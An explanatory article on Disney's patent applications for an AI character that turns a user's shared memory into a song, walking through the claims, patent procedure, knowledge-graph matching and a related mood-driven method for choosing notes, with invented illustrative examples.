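# Disney's patent application for an AI character that turns memories into songs

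## What was reported in October 2026, and what a patent application is

Disney has applied for a US patent on an AI character that asks a person to share a memory and then makes a song, a poem or a dance from the answer. The character could appear on a screen or take the form of a machine. The application, filed in March 2023, lists seven inventors. The US Patent and Trademark Office, the federal agency that examines patent applications, published it in April 2024.

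The idea returned to the news on 26 October 2026, when the Disney news site Laughing Place published *Disney AI Could Turn Your Memories Into Songs* (2026). The article was about a Disney patent application for AI that makes songs from people's favourite memories. According to the article, the technology could take the form of a phone app or a physical character like an Audio-Animatronic. Laughing Place drew on Patentlyze, a website that summarises large companies' new patent documents in plain English.

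Audio-Animatronic is Disney's trade name for the robotic figures in its parks that move in time with sound. A conventional figure repeats one programmed performance for every audience, so it could not sing about a particular visitor's memory. Some Disney figures already respond to the people around them. Disney's *Autonomous Characters* describes the Vyloo, creatures in the queue for a Guardians of the Galaxy ride in California. Its designers used computer vision and AI so that the creatures could interact with visitors without following a script.

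Laughing Place's description fits a patent application that had been public for two and a half years. *AI Generated Creative Content Based on Shared Memories* (Kennedy, Fidaleo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an AI character prompts a user to share a memory, identifies a mood from it, and receives a "creative composition" to match. Disney Enterprises, Inc. filed it as US application 18/119,737 (the song application) on 9 March 2023, and the patent office published it as US 2024/0135212 A1 on 25 April 2024. The inventors are Michael Barron, Anthony P. Dohi, Douglas A. Fidaleo, Benjamin Hwang, Prutsdom Jiarathanakul, James R. Kennedy and Komath Naveen Kumar. The claims, which Prosecution Insights' *AI Generated Creative Content Based on Shared Memories* reproduces from the examiner's file, cover "a digital character or a machine", which matches the two forms Laughing Place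 described.

A good match still does not prove which application was reported, because companies often file several around one idea. On the same day, Disney also filed *Emotionally Responsive Artificial Intelligence Interactive Character* (Fidaleo, Kennedy and Barron, 2024; application 18/119,716, the conversation application), which describes a character that looks up memories in much the same way but uses them to hold a conversation. Identifying the document reported in October 2026 requires some knowledge of how the patent office processes applications.

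### From filing to grant

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, which in the United States usually ends 20 years after the filing date. In exchange, the applicant has to tell the public how the invention works.

A patent application has two main parts. The description, with its drawings, explains the invention in enough detail for a specialist to build it. The claims are numbered sentences that define what the applicant wants exclusive rights over, and anything that appears only in the description gets no such rights. The song application has 20 claims. Claim 1 covers the whole system in broad terms, and later claims add details: in claim 3, the mood depends on how the user's voice sounds; in claim 6, the composition is music or choreography; and in claim 8, a large language model writes the words. A broad claim is worth more to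 its owner but is easier to defeat, because earlier inventions are more likely to fall within it. If it is defeated, the narrower claims may still hold.

The office keeps a new application confidential at first and normally publishes it 18 months after filing. Ace's *Are AI Enhanced Animatronics Coming to Disney Parks?* covered a typical case, a Disney application on projections for animatronic figures that also lists Fidaleo as an inventor. Disney filed it on 1 March 2024, and the office published it on 4 September 2025. The song application was published after only thirteen and a half months. The most likely reason is that the 18 months run from the earliest filing the applicant relies on, and applicants often begin with a "provisional" application, a cheaper placeholder that secures a date. A provisional from about October 2022 would explain the shorter wait.

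Examination follows a separate schedule from publication. An examiner who specialises in the field searches earlier patents, papers and products, then assesses whether the law allows a patent on this kind of thing, whether the invention is new, whether it would have been obvious to a skilled person, and whether the description is adequate. The examiner sends the applicant a written decision, called an office action. Patentlyze's *Microsoft Files Patent to Rewrite What Speakers Say in Live Video* (2026) describes an application that Microsoft filed on 29 April 2025 and the office published exactly 18 months later, on 29 October 2026. The examiner had already rejected the claims by then.

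The examiner rejected all 20 claims in the song application in November 2025. First rejections like this are routine, as Patentlyze says. The applicant can reply by narrowing the claims or by arguing that the examiner is wrong, and the exchange may go several rounds. Even after a "final" rejection, the applicant can appeal or pay for another round. The process ends when the applicant gives up, or when the examiner allows the claims, the applicant pays a fee and the office grants the patent. By Prosecution Insights' count, the same examiner had granted 480 of 643 completed cases, or 75%, so the rejection alone was weak evidence of how the case would end.

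While an application is pending, its owner may file a *continuation*, a second application with the same description and effective date but new claims. Companies often do this when the first application is about to be approved, to try for additional or broader rights. The 18-month wait before publication runs from the effective date, so it has usually passed by the time a company files a continuation of an old application, and the office publishes the continuation within a few months.

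The code at the end of a document's number shows its stage. A1 marks a published application, and B2 marks a granted patent whose application the office had already published. The office publishes applications on Thursdays and grants patents on Tuesdays, so the date given in a news story can also help show which one it describes.

### Which document Laughing Place reported on

The best evidence comes from a second tracking site. Nebula's *Disney patents method for training AI characters to speak in character* lists other recent Disney documents, two of which concern characters that make art from shared memories. One is a patent granted on 8 September 2026. The other is an application published on 22 October 2026, the Thursday before Laughing Place's Monday story.

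| Document | Date | Stage | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2024/0135212 A1 | 25 April 2024 | Published application | The song application |
| US 2024/0135202 A1 | 25 April 2024 | Published application | The conversation application |
| US 12,731,056 B2 | 8 September 2026 | Granted patent | "AI character that creates art from your shared memories" (Nebula's wording) |
| US 2026/0330272 A1 | 22 October 2026 | Published application | "AI characters that create art from shared memories" (Nebula's wording) |

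The report is most likely about the October publication. Patentlyze covers new documents quickly (its Microsoft article appeared the day after that application came out), so it is far more likely to have written about a document published four days earlier than about one from 2024. The two 2026 documents are also consistent with each other. If Disney overcame the November 2025 rejection, the song application would have become the patent granted on 8 September, and the 22 October publication would be a continuation that Disney filed before the grant.

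That reconstruction is probable but unconfirmed. Neither the headline nor the summary line of the Laughing Place article includes a publication number. Nebula's list has no inventors or application numbers that would tie the 2026 documents to the 2023 filing, and Nebula writes its own titles. For instance, the patent it lists as a "method for training AI characters to speak in character" is officially titled "Machine learning model-based generation of digital personas". So "art from shared memories", which resembles the title "Creative Content Based on Shared Memories", is Nebula's paraphrase rather than an official title. The timing is also a little tight. Prosecution Insights still showed the song application at its first rejection on 19 April 2026, which leaves less than five months for the remaining steps to a grant. That is quick, but quite possible if Disney had already replied.

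The uncertainty affects the legal position more than the technology. A continuation may not add new material to the description, so if the October document is one, it describes the invention as Disney did in its 2023 filing. Its claims could differ, as could their chances of being granted. Either way, the idea was not new in October 2026. The business newsletter The Daily Upside had already covered it in *Disney generative AI patent taps into users memories*, which discussed the prospect of personalised music and the privacy questions it raises.

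### Neither a grant nor a product

News coverage often confuses patent applications with granted patents. *New Disney patent could help guests select rides based on user preferences* (2026), an article in the attractions trade publication blooloop, reported that Disney "has been granted" patent US-20260245439-A1 on 20 August 2026. The A1 shows that this was a published application. The date was also a Thursday, when the US patent office publishes applications; it issues patents on Tuesdays. Disney had filed the application on 14 February 2025, about 18 months earlier, and the office routinely publishes nearly every application after about that long.

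People often say "filing a patent" when they mean filing an application, which makes it easy to confuse an application with a granted patent. Disney Food Blog's *3 new patents that could change Disney rides forever* (2026) does this with an illusion of a rising or falling ride vehicle. Nebula uses "Disney patents..." in headlines about both applications and granted patents, although it labels the stage further down the page. Such headlines are sometimes correct. Young (2026), in *Disney patents AI that lets costumed characters talk to guests*, reported a grant in the first week of November 2026 for costumes with microphones, cameras and a language model. A reader who saw that story and the Laughing Place story a few days apart could easily have thought they reported the same kind of news.

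Disney cannot use a pending application to stop a competitor from building an app that turns memories into songs. It may never get a patent, or it may get one much narrower than the published claims suggest.

A granted patent doesn't mean there will be a product either. Nebula prints a similar warning under its summaries: "A patent filing is not a product announcement." US law generally favours whoever files first, so companies file early, often long before they know whether an idea is affordable or any good. An application also costs very little compared with a theme park attraction, and a company can use a patent to keep rivals out, or license it, without ever building the invention. GreyB's *Disney Patents* counts 200 applications that Disney filed in 2023, the year of the song application, and Prosecution Insights' *Disney Enterprises Inc* counts 116 patents granted to the company in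 the year to 29 May 2026. Most of these will never lead to anything a visitor can see. When Morris (2022) wrote in *Fortune* about a Disney patent for images of characters that could perform stunts no costumed human could manage, the company said it had no immediate plan to use the technology.

### The computing terms in the claims

Disney's claims rely on a *machine-learning model*, a program that gets its behaviour from examples. A programmer who wanted to detect holidays in people's stories could write rules by hand, such as looking for "beach" or "hotel", but the list would never be complete. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects many stories labelled with the right answers, and the computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its guesses come close to those answers. The trained model can then make a reasonable guess about a new story. In the claims, to "predict"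 the features of a user's memory means to make a best guess about what the memory contains, not to forecast the future.

A *large language model* is a machine-learning model trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It can write whole paragraphs or verses by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text and adding it to the passage. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made these models famous, had been public for a little over three months when Disney filed the song application. In the claims, a large language model writes the poem or the lyrics.

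A *knowledge graph* stores facts as points joined by named links. The points are people, places, activities or feelings, and each link names the relationship between two of them. Suppose a woman named Ana tells the character: "My grandfather Leo taught me to skate on the pond behind his house. I was so proud." A small knowledge graph of that memory could look like this:

```
Ana      -- grandchild of -->  Leo
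Leo      -- taught ---------->  skating
Ana      -- learned --------->  skating
skating  -- took place at --->  the pond
the pond -- is behind ------->  Leo's house
Ana      -- felt ------------>  pride
```

With the memory in this form, a program can answer a question whose answer isn't in any single line. For example, it can find who was with Ana at the pond by following links from the pond to skating and from skating to Leo. Some of the links also form a loop from Ana to Leo to skating and back to Ana. Disney's claims cover memory stores in the form of both cyclic graphs, which contain such loops, and acyclic graphs, which don't.

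Graphs also make two memories easy to compare. Suppose the AI character has an invented past in which an aunt taught it to swim in a lake. Ana's story and the character's share hardly any words, but their graphs have nearly the same shape because each connects an older relative, a lesson and a stretch of water. Claim 10 of the song application covers storing the user's memory in the same data structure as the character's, so that the software can use one to find its counterpart in the other.

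## 2023: how the filed system gets from a question to a song

In March 2023, Disney wanted to solve a problem with AI music. Its patent application, as quoted by The Daily Upside, states that music can "trigger an emotional response or evoke memories in a listener", but that AI music had "only crude ability to mimic traditionally composed music" and could be "off-putting rather than enjoyable".

A listening test gives the complaint some support. The University of York's *AI-generated music inferior to human-composed works, according to study* (2023), published 26 days after Disney filed, describes a study in which 50 people with a high level of musical knowledge heard excerpts written by human composers and by computer programs. The programs included deep learning systems (machine-learning models built from many layers of simple calculating units). The researchers found the AI music inferior.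 However, people who know music well are probably harder to please than a family at a theme park, and a piece can be worse than a human composer's without being off-putting.

The system chooses a piece's subject and mood based on a memory the user has just told. None of the 20 claims includes a step to make a melody better or a recording cleaner. Disney apparently hoped that a fitting subject and mood would make computer-written music more moving.

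### Claim 1, step by step

Claim 1 covers a system only if it has every part the claim lists. The hardware is an ordinary computer with a processor and storage. The storage holds the software, a trained machine-learning model, and a "memory data structure" that contains the AI character's own memories, which are in place before anyone uses the system. Disney's description, as The Daily Upside quotes it, defines an AI character as something meant to "be perceived by humans as a unique individual with its own personality", and having memories makes that personality easier to believe in.

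The software then carries out six operations, which Kennedy and colleagues also list in the application's abstract. The claims include no worked example, so this invented one continues Ana's story about learning to skate, which she tells to a robotic toy otter called Moss. Writers have stored three memories for Moss. In these memories, Moss felt proud when its Aunt Fern taught it to swim in a lake, frightened when it got lost in fog on a river, and content when it ate blackberries on a raft with a friend.

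**Elicit.** The software uses the character to ask the user for a "reminiscence." Moss asks the description's sample question, "What is your favorite memory?", and Ana answers, "My grandfather Leo taught me to skate on the pond behind his house. I was so proud." Claim 1 requires the request to come through the character, so a website that collected memories on a plain form would lack this step. Ana could type her answer, because the claim doesn't require her to speak.

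**Predict.** The trained model takes Ana's answer and predicts at least one "user memory feature". The claims don't define that term, but it most naturally means one element of the memory, such as a person, a place, an activity or a feeling. The model might produce *grandfather*, *skating lesson*, *pond* and *pride* from Ana's two sentences. It might also produce *winter*, which she never mentioned but which skating on a pond suggests.

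**Identify.** The software searches the character's stored memories for features that correspond to those in the user's memory. Features could correspond in several ways. Ana's memory and Moss's swimming lesson both contain pride, which is an exact match. A pond and a lake are similar, and a grandfather and an aunt are different relatives who play the same part in the story. A simple program could count each of these as a match and rank the stored memories by number of matches. The swimming lesson would score four, for the older relative, the lesson, the water and the pride, while the memories of the fog and the raft would score one each, for the water. Claim 1 covers any such method without requiring a particular one.

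Next the software uses features of the user's memory to **determine** the mood modifier, which sets the emotional tone of the piece. The modifier's form is also open, so it could be a word such as "proud", or a pair of numbers for how happy and how energetic the music should be. The mood comes from Ana's memory, not from the one in Moss's store. If she had added that Leo died last year and that she misses him, the modifier might have been "wistful", even though the best match in Moss's store would still have been the happy swimming lesson.

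**Produce.** The software makes a "creative composition" based on the mood modifier and the character's matching memories. For Ana, that could be a bright, bouncy song that begins:

> Aunt Fern let go in the middle of the lake.
> I yelled at her, and then I was afloat.

**Provide.** Finally, the software passes the composition to the character. Claim 1 ends there, without requiring Moss to sing the song or Ana to hear it, and claim 4 adds the performance.

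The whole sequence fits into four lines of shorthand, where *r* is the user's reminiscence and *M* is the character's store of memories:

```
u = predict(r)       features of the user's memory
c = match(u, M)      corresponding features of the character's memories
m = mood(u)          the mood modifier
s = compose(m, c)    the composition
```

The user's features, *u*, don't appear in the last line, but they determine which of the character's memories go into the song and what its mood is.

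### Whose memory the song is about

The system in claim 1 can answer a visitor's memory with a song about someone else's life, although a headline like *Disney AI Could Turn Your Memories Into Songs* suggests the song will be about the visitor's own. Ana tells Moss about her grandfather and gets back a song about an otter's aunt, which doesn't mention Leo, the skates or the pond. The effect would be more like a friend answering "something like that happened to me". This also fits the application's title, since the memories are "shared" both because Ana tells hers and because she and Moss have one in common.

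Claim 1 doesn't rule out a more personal song. The composition has to be based on the mood and the character's memories, but it can draw on other things as well, because adding an ingredient doesn't normally take a system outside a claim worded like this one. Moss could sing a duet of the two memories and stay within it:

> Leo let go, and you slid across the ice.
> Fern let go, and I found out I could float.

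The evidence from the description suggests that the songs are personal, but doesn't settle how personal. The Daily Upside describes customised music or video "based on a person's memories or experiences", but this is the newsletter's own summary and would fit either of Moss's songs. None of the passages it quotes from Disney puts a name or an event from the user's life into a finished composition. The summary also loosely describes the system as translating the user's memories into the AI character, whereas the claims keep the user's memory separate from the character's store and have the software look for a correspondence between them.

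Disney may have had two reasons for building the song from the character's memories, though both are inferences. First, writers could check all of Moss's memories in advance, so the song's material would suit the character and contain nothing cruel or indecent, whatever a visitor said. Second, mistakes would do less damage. A song that got the name of Ana's grandfather wrong would be worse than no song. If the song were about Aunt Fern, it would be unaffected if the model misheard "Leo" as "Theo".

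The drawback is that the song is less personal to Ana. A boy whose sister taught him to ride a bicycle might be matched to the same swimming lesson, and if he was proud too, he could get much the same song. With only three stored memories, Moss would repeat itself within an hour in a busy shop. Some visitors would tell a story that resembles none of the stored memories. Claim 1 covers only systems that find a match, so it includes no fallback for these visitors.

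The role of the character's memories also makes what Disney tried to patent much narrower than the general idea of turning memories into songs. An app that sends a user's typed memory straight to a song generator would very likely fall outside claim 1, because it has no character with a stored past to match that memory against.

### What the narrower claims add

Claims 2 to 10 each take in everything from an earlier claim and add a detail. Kennedy and colleagues arranged them as follows.

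| Claim | Builds on | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | People wrote the character's memories, or a computer synthesised them, or both |
| 3 | 1 | The user speaks, and the mood depends on the prosody of the speech |
| 4 | 1 | The software makes the character perform the composition |
| 5 | 4 | The character is a digital character or a machine |
| 6 | 1 | The composition includes music or choreography |
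| 7 | 1 | The composition includes a poem or lyrics |
| 8 | 7 | A large language model writes the poem or lyrics |
| 9 | 1 | The character's memories form an undirected cyclic graph or an acyclic graph |
| 10 | 1 | The software puts the user's memory into a graph with the same structure as the character's store |

Claims 11 to 20 restate the system as a method, meaning a series of steps. Applicants often claim an invention both ways because a system claim is useful against companies that make or sell the machine, and a method claim against companies that run the process.

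Under claim 2, Disney could create a character's memories by hand, by computer, or with a mixture of the two. Memories written by people are slow to produce but easy to keep in character. A computer could supply thousands, which would help with the repetition problem, but someone would have to check them for contradictions about Moss's childhood. In a mixed system, a writer might invent the swimming lesson and have a language model add the weather and what Aunt Fern packed for lunch.

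Prosody, in claim 3, is the pitch, pace, rhythm and loudness of speech, and it can change the song. If Ana says "I was so proud" slowly and quietly, with her voice falling at the end, her words suggest pride but her delivery suggests grief. Claim 3 includes everything in claim 1, so the mood depends on both the memory's content and the voice, but the claim has no rule for when the two conflict. One designer might follow the voice and give Ana a slow, tender version of the swimming song. Another might average the two signals and end up with something blandly cheerful. Both approaches assume that software can detect feeling in a voice, which critics of emotion recognition dispute.

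The word "song" doesn't appear in the 20 claims. Claim 6 adds music and claim 7 adds lyrics, each directly to claim 1, so no claim requires both. A song would still fall under both claims 6 and 7. A wordless melody, a spoken poem or a dance would fit claim 1 equally well, though songs are the most marketable example of what Disney described.

Claim 8 doesn't specify what the large language model receives. In a simple version, the software could turn the mood modifier and the matching memory into an instruction such as "Write eight proud, cheerful lines in the voice of an otter whose aunt taught it to swim." The memory-matching half of the system could then work with any capable language model, including one trained by another company. The software would already have chosen the subject, singer and mood, so the language model would only have to write the rhyming lines.

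### Why the memories are in graphs

Claims 9 and 10 mention graphs, which could help distinguish memories that share the same features. A plain list of the features in Ana's memory would be *Leo, skating, pond, pride*. The list would be the same if Ana had skated on the pond by herself and felt proud of Leo for winning a medal. The graphs would differ, because only the original story has a link marked "taught" from Leo to skating. Software that compared only lists could answer the medal story with Moss's swimming lesson, even though the medal story isn't about being taught.

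Under claim 10, the software uses graphs of both memories in its search for a match. Moss's swimming lesson would look like this, in the same notation as Ana's memory in the previous section:

```
Moss      -- nephew of ------>  Fern
Fern      -- taught --------->  swimming
Moss      -- learned -------->  swimming
swimming  -- took place at -->  the lake
Moss      -- felt ----------->  pride
```

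A program can compare Ana's graph with this one by matching Ana to Moss, Leo to Fern, skating to swimming and the pond to the lake. The links marked "taught", "learned", "took place at" and "felt" then agree, and the family links nearly agree. One link has no match, because Ana's pond is behind Leo's house but Moss's lake has no recorded location. Almost any match between two lives would be partial like this, so a working system would need a threshold for how much agreement is enough, which the claims don't set.

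Claim 9 covers "an undirected cyclic graph or an acyclic graph", and the same memory could be either, depending on whether the programmer keeps the arrows on the links. Without arrows, Moss's graph is cyclic, because a loop runs from Moss to Fern to swimming and back to Moss. With arrows, it is acyclic, because the loop's two arrows at swimming both point towards it, so no path can continue round the loop. Keeping the arrows helps with stories about people, because they distinguish "Leo taught Ana" from "Ana taught Leo".

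### Toys, apps and what the system would keep

The claims specify almost no hardware. Claim 5 covers "a digital character or a machine", and no claim mentions a microphone, camera or loudspeaker, although the spoken reminiscence in claim 3 would need something to pick up the sound. The claims also don't require the computer to be inside the character, so Moss could be a cheap toy with a wireless connection to a server that does all the processing and sends back a song.

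The description is more specific. According to The Daily Upside, Disney listed physical objects such as toys and animatronics, and digital characters that people would reach through an app or augmented or virtual reality (computer images laid over a view of the real world, or replacing it). The phone app in Laughing Place's summary is missing from the 2023 claims but appears in the 2023 description. A continuation would carry the same description, so the app is slight further evidence that the document in the news in October 2026 is a continuation, though plenty of other Disney applications could mention apps too.

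In any of its forms, the character could build up a record of each user. The patent description includes an interaction history "dedicated to cumulative interactions" with the AI character, so Moss could greet Ana on a second visit by asking whether she had been skating lately. The Daily Upside also reports that the system may collect data on how a user relates to people and things, with labels such as "enjoys", "loves" and "dislikes". Those labels could serve as links in a graph. After one conversation, Ana's record might include *Ana enjoys skating* and *Ana loves Leo*. The software would have inferred the second, since she never said it.

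To address privacy, the memory databases in Disney's application would not retain personally identifying information like age, gender or race, according to The Daily Upside. Those examples don't settle whether the system would keep Leo's name and the pond behind his house, which help make the memory Ana's but could also help a stranger identify her. If the system deleted them, only an older relative, a skating lesson and some pride would remain. That would be enough to find Moss's swimming lesson again, but hardly enough to convince Ana that Moss remembered her.

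The claims also omit the privacy limit. They require the system to store the character's memories, but they neither require nor forbid keeping the user's memory once the song is finished. A version that deletes what Ana said as soon as she walks away and a version that keeps every word could both fall within claim 1.

### What the claims leave open

The biggest gap is that no claim has a step for turning notes into audio or lyrics into singing, although claim 6 covers music. A "composition" could be a finished recording or a list of notes for a synthesiser to play. Patent offices use classification codes to sort inventions by field, and this application has one for probabilistic models and another, G10L 25/63, for analysing speech to estimate a person's emotional state. Neither belongs to G10H, the class for electronic musical instruments. By this classification, the invention is about understanding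 the user, and music is its output. Disney's sequence application, filed seven weeks earlier, had described a way of choosing notes one at a time to suit a mood.

The claims and the abstract don't specify any training data. The most obvious choice for the model that predicts memory features would be a large number of personal stories in which people had labeled the relatives, places, activities and feelings. The quality of those labels would matter a good deal. A model trained on adults' written anecdotes might do badly with a six-year-old who answers Moss with "the time we had the dog and then the other dog."

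The claims and abstract contain no test results, and patent lawyers wouldn't expect them to. US law lets inventors apply without having built the invention, so the application is good evidence that Disney's researchers had thought the system through by March 2023, but weak evidence that a working version existed. It also doesn't resolve the original complaint about AI music, because listeners who find synthetic singing off-putting may feel the same when the subject is well chosen.

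### The conversation application

The conversation application shares most of this machinery. Fidaleo and colleagues describe the same kind of computer, with the same store of character memories and a trained model. The software receives a communication from the user, predicts the memory features in it and finds the character's corresponding memories. The difference is in the output, which is a reply. In the shorthand used for the song application, the last two lines become one:

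```
reply = respond(u, c)
```

Claim 1 of the conversation application has no mood modifier, which is surprising for an invention titled "Emotionally Responsive Artificial Intelligence Interactive Character". Any response to Ana's feelings would have to come from the memory features, such as the pride in both memories. The user's features, *u*, now go directly into the result, so Moss could say, "My aunt taught me to swim, and I was furious when she let go. Did Leo let go of you?" This reply uses both memories, as the claim requires, whereas Leo's appearance is optional in claim 1 of the song application.

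The conversation application also has a looser starting point. Its software only has to receive "interaction data" about something the user communicated, whereas the song application's character has to elicit a reminiscence. Ana could mention the pond in passing while complaining about the cold, and Moss could start from that remark.

The examiner's decision on Kennedy and colleagues' application compares claims from both filings, which also differ in how they use a large language model. In the song application, the model writes the poem or lyrics. In claim 3 of the conversation application, it generates at least one candidate reply, which the software then evaluates. If a candidate for Moss were "I've never been near water," software with access to the character's store could reject it because it contradicts the swimming lesson. The claim doesn't specify the test, so the software could instead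 screen for rudeness or length. A songwriting system could check its lyrics in the same way, but claim 8 of the song application doesn't include such a check.

Claim 5 of the conversation application covers a virtual character that responds with speech, a gesture, a facial expression or a posture, so a digital Moss could answer Ana's story by puffing out its chest. Other claims repeat the song application's wording almost exactly, including the choice between human-written and synthesised memories, the two types of graph, and the user graph with a matching structure. All three inventors of the conversation application are among the seven on the song application. The overlap between the two applications was one of the examiner's objections in 2025.

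Because of this overlap, a designer could use one store of memories and one prediction model for a character that chats with Ana until she tells a story worth singing about, and then sings. The song application needs a conversation like this anyway, since few people will share a favourite memory on demand with a character they have just met.

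## 2023: how mood steers each note, word or gesture

The song application covers a composition that suits a mood, but its claims don't explain how a computer would choose the notes. Disney had described one way to choose them seven weeks earlier in *Automated Performative Sequence Generation* (Butler, Kumar and Ayala, 2024; US 18/098,008), filed on 17 January 2023. This sequence application describes a system that builds a performance one element at a time and uses mood to help choose each element. The patent office published both applications on 25 April 2024.

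The two applications share one inventor, Komath Naveen Kumar, who had worked on machine emotion before. Trea's *Komath Naveen Kumar*, a list of the inventor's patents and applications, includes a Disney patent from July 2021 on emotionally expressive synthesised audio. Little else links the two applications. The song application's claims and abstract don't mention the sequence application, and the examiner compared the song application's claims only with those of the conversation application. The sequence application claims priority only from its own provisional of 20 October 2022. There is no direct evidence that Disney meant the two inventions to work together, though it may have.

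The provisional's date, 20 October 2022, makes it more likely that the song application also began with a provisional that month. Eighteen months after that date was Saturday 20 April 2024, and the patent office published both applications the following Thursday.

### What Disney thought was wrong with AI performers

According to the description in Disney's patent application, AI performers typically project "a single synthesized persona" that lacks a distinctive personality and is "unable to credibly express mood". A human performer's voice, face and posture, by contrast, change with excitement or disappointment. Patent descriptions usually open with a complaint like this because the applicant needs a problem to solve, so it is better evidence of Disney's goals than of other systems' quality.

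Disney also wanted more control than a machine-learning model usually gives. It is usually hard to see why such a model made a particular choice, and often the only way to change its style is to change its training data. Recording enough nervous or cheerful performances to cover every situation takes a long time. Disney instead proposed a system that an expert, such as a composer or an animator, could adjust directly and with predictable results.

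### Choosing the next element

A sequence can be almost anything a performer does step by step. Disney's main example is a chord progression, the series of chords (notes played together) under a melody. The description also lists video frames, and the movements, postures and facial expressions of a robot or animated character. The general wording would also cover single notes and spoken words, though they aren't among these examples.

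The software starts with an existing element, such as the opening chord, and uses it with other information about the user to work out one or more *mood drivers*. Disney defines a mood as a passing emotional state, such as happy or anxious, and a mood driver as any characteristic related to the user that may influence the mood of the performance. The description gives four kinds of mood driver.

| Mood driver | Where the software finds it | Example |
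|---|---|---|
| Emotional state | The element the user supplied | A minor chord suggests melancholy, a major chord optimism |
| Physical state | The user's voice, posture, gestures or face | Tone of voice suggests tiredness or excitement |
| Location | GPS, a radio tag or a beacon | The user's position |
| Surroundings | Microphones or cameras | Noise from a crowd |

The first kind of driver could make a mood hard to leave. A minor chord suggests melancholy, which makes another minor chord more likely, and the music may stay gloomy until one of the other drivers changes. The drivers can also conflict, for example when a tired child talks to a character beside a cheering crowd. Disney's description lets the software add the drivers together, multiply them or use some other function, so whoever builds the system has to make the hard decision about how to combine them.

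The song application gets its mood modifier from the content of a story, which is not one of the four drivers in this method. An engineer could combine the two inventions by adding the mood modifier as a fifth driver.

A trained model then proposes candidates for the next element and estimates the probability that each should come next. After this, the software gives each candidate an *aptness score* based on *expertise data*, which is specialist knowledge about what works in a given art.

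In music, the expertise data could be a set of rules written by hand from music theory. Disney mentions Roman numeral analysis, which labels each chord by its position in the key. In C major, the C chord is I and the G chord is V. In G major, G is I and D is V. Moving from V to I sounds like an arrival in both keys, so one rule can cover both. *Controllable AI-Driven Chord Generation Using Transformer Language Models*, a paper in a Vanderbilt University student journal, describes a chord generator that uses the same notation. The paper defines a coherent progression as one in which each chord follows logically from the last, stays grounded in the key and helps create a sense of direction and resolution. A ruleset for aptness would have to turn judgements like these into numbers.

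Mood affects the choice twice. In the system that Butler and colleagues describe, the model uses the mood drivers when it proposes candidates, and the software uses them again when it scores aptness. In shorthand:

```
d    = drivers(x)            mood drivers, where x is the latest element
p(y) = model(y, x, d)        probability of candidate y
a(y) = aptness(y, x, d, k)   aptness of y, where k is the expertise data
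next = the candidate with the best combination of p and a
```

### An example with three notes

Suppose Moss, the toy otter, is singing Ana a proud song in C major and has just reached a G. The model proposes the F just below, the A just above, and the next C up. The F has the highest probability because tunes often move by small steps, but a falling line doesn't sound very proud. The C scores well for aptness because it is a confident leap up to the home note of the key. The A also rises, but only slightly, and it leaves the line unsettled.

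| Candidate | Probability | Aptness | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| High C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.6 |

On probability alone, Moss would sing the F. Once the software multiplies the two numbers, the high C wins easily.

Multiplication is only an illustration, and Disney's own example adds the two scores. Adding them also selects the high C, but the two methods can give different results. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.8 and an aptness of 0.1, and another has 0.2 and 0.6. The first has the higher sum, 0.9 to 0.8, but the second has the higher product, 0.12 to 0.08. Multiplication penalizes a very low score on either measure more heavily, so it would do more to keep out a note that is common but wrong for the mood.

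It would also fit Disney's description of the approach as "Bayesian". Bayes' rule updates a prior belief with evidence by multiplying the two. Here the expert knowledge is the prior belief and the trained model supplies the evidence.

Addition works better than multiplication with a weighting factor that lets the user favour either the rules or the model. If Ana cut the weight of aptness to a quarter, the sums would become 0.55 for the F, 0.525 for the high C and 0.30 for the A, so Moss would sing the F after all. If the scores were multiplied, the same change would shrink all three results by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged.

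Without a weighting factor, the two numbers carry equal weight but may not have equal influence. The probabilities of all possible next elements add up to 1, so with fifty candidates the average probability would be at most 0.02, while aptness scores might range from 0 to 1. In a simple sum, the aptness scores from the rules would then almost entirely determine which element is chosen.

A different mood could reverse the result. If Ana were speaking slowly and sadly, the falling F might have an aptness of 0.8, the high C 0.2 and the A 0.3. Multiplying these by the same probabilities as before would give 0.40, 0.06 and 0.06, so Moss would sing the F. In a real system the probabilities would probably change too, because the model also takes the mood drivers into account.

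### From one choice to a whole performance

The software builds a longer sequence by repeating the process from each element it chooses. The result can be poor even if every choice was the best one available at the time. For example, if high C is the top of Moss's range, a song that reaches it in the first line can't go any higher later. Disney describes a possible remedy, in which the software completes the sequence and then modifies it to suit the user's mood and the expertise data.

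Users could also choose the songs that the model learns from, so that its chord progressions sound familiar. Ana could pick the records her grandfather used to play. Disney says that progressions from purely data-driven systems "do not always sound cohesive", so it adds music theory as a check. But it also says that breaking the rules often gives a composition its flair, and it uses mood to help decide when to break them.

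The same process could animate a character. The elements would be poses and expressions, and the expertise data would be animation rules, such as having a character crouch before it jumps. Disney wanted to combine large movements with tiny ones that create an illusion of thought, and compared the spontaneity it hoped for to a jazz musician's riffing. Moss might glance down and take a breath before puffing out its chest. If the same mood drivers controlled both the music and the movement, Moss would be less likely to slump while singing about a triumph.

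### Scoring notes or describing a song

Today's best-known song generators give users much less access to the process. Suno and Udio make whole songs from a text description, according to Wikipedia's *Music and artificial intelligence*. A user can ask for a proud song about learning to swim but can't look up how well each chord scored for pride. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes using generative AI as entering a prompt, pushing a button and hoping for the best.

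With explicit scores, a composer can make small corrections. If Moss's proud songs all sound like fanfares, the composer can find the rule that rewards upward leaps and weaken it. To change the output of a model without such rules, developers often *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on selected examples. In *AI-Generated Music*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, Li (2024) fine-tuned MusicGen, Meta's music generator, for particular styles. Fine-tuning requires suitable examples, and its side effects are harder to predict than those of changing one rule.

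Disney's method is only partly transparent. The rules explain the aptness scores, but the probabilities may come from an opaque model. The rules also can't add candidates, so the software will never choose a chord that the model didn't propose, even a perfect one.

The Anticipatory Music Transformer, a model that Stanford HAI describes, gives musicians detailed control without a rulebook. It works with symbolic music, meaning written notes instead of recorded sound. A composer can write part of a song and use the model to fill in the rest, add an accompaniment or create variations. It is better suited to someone who can already write music than to a visitor talking to a toy.

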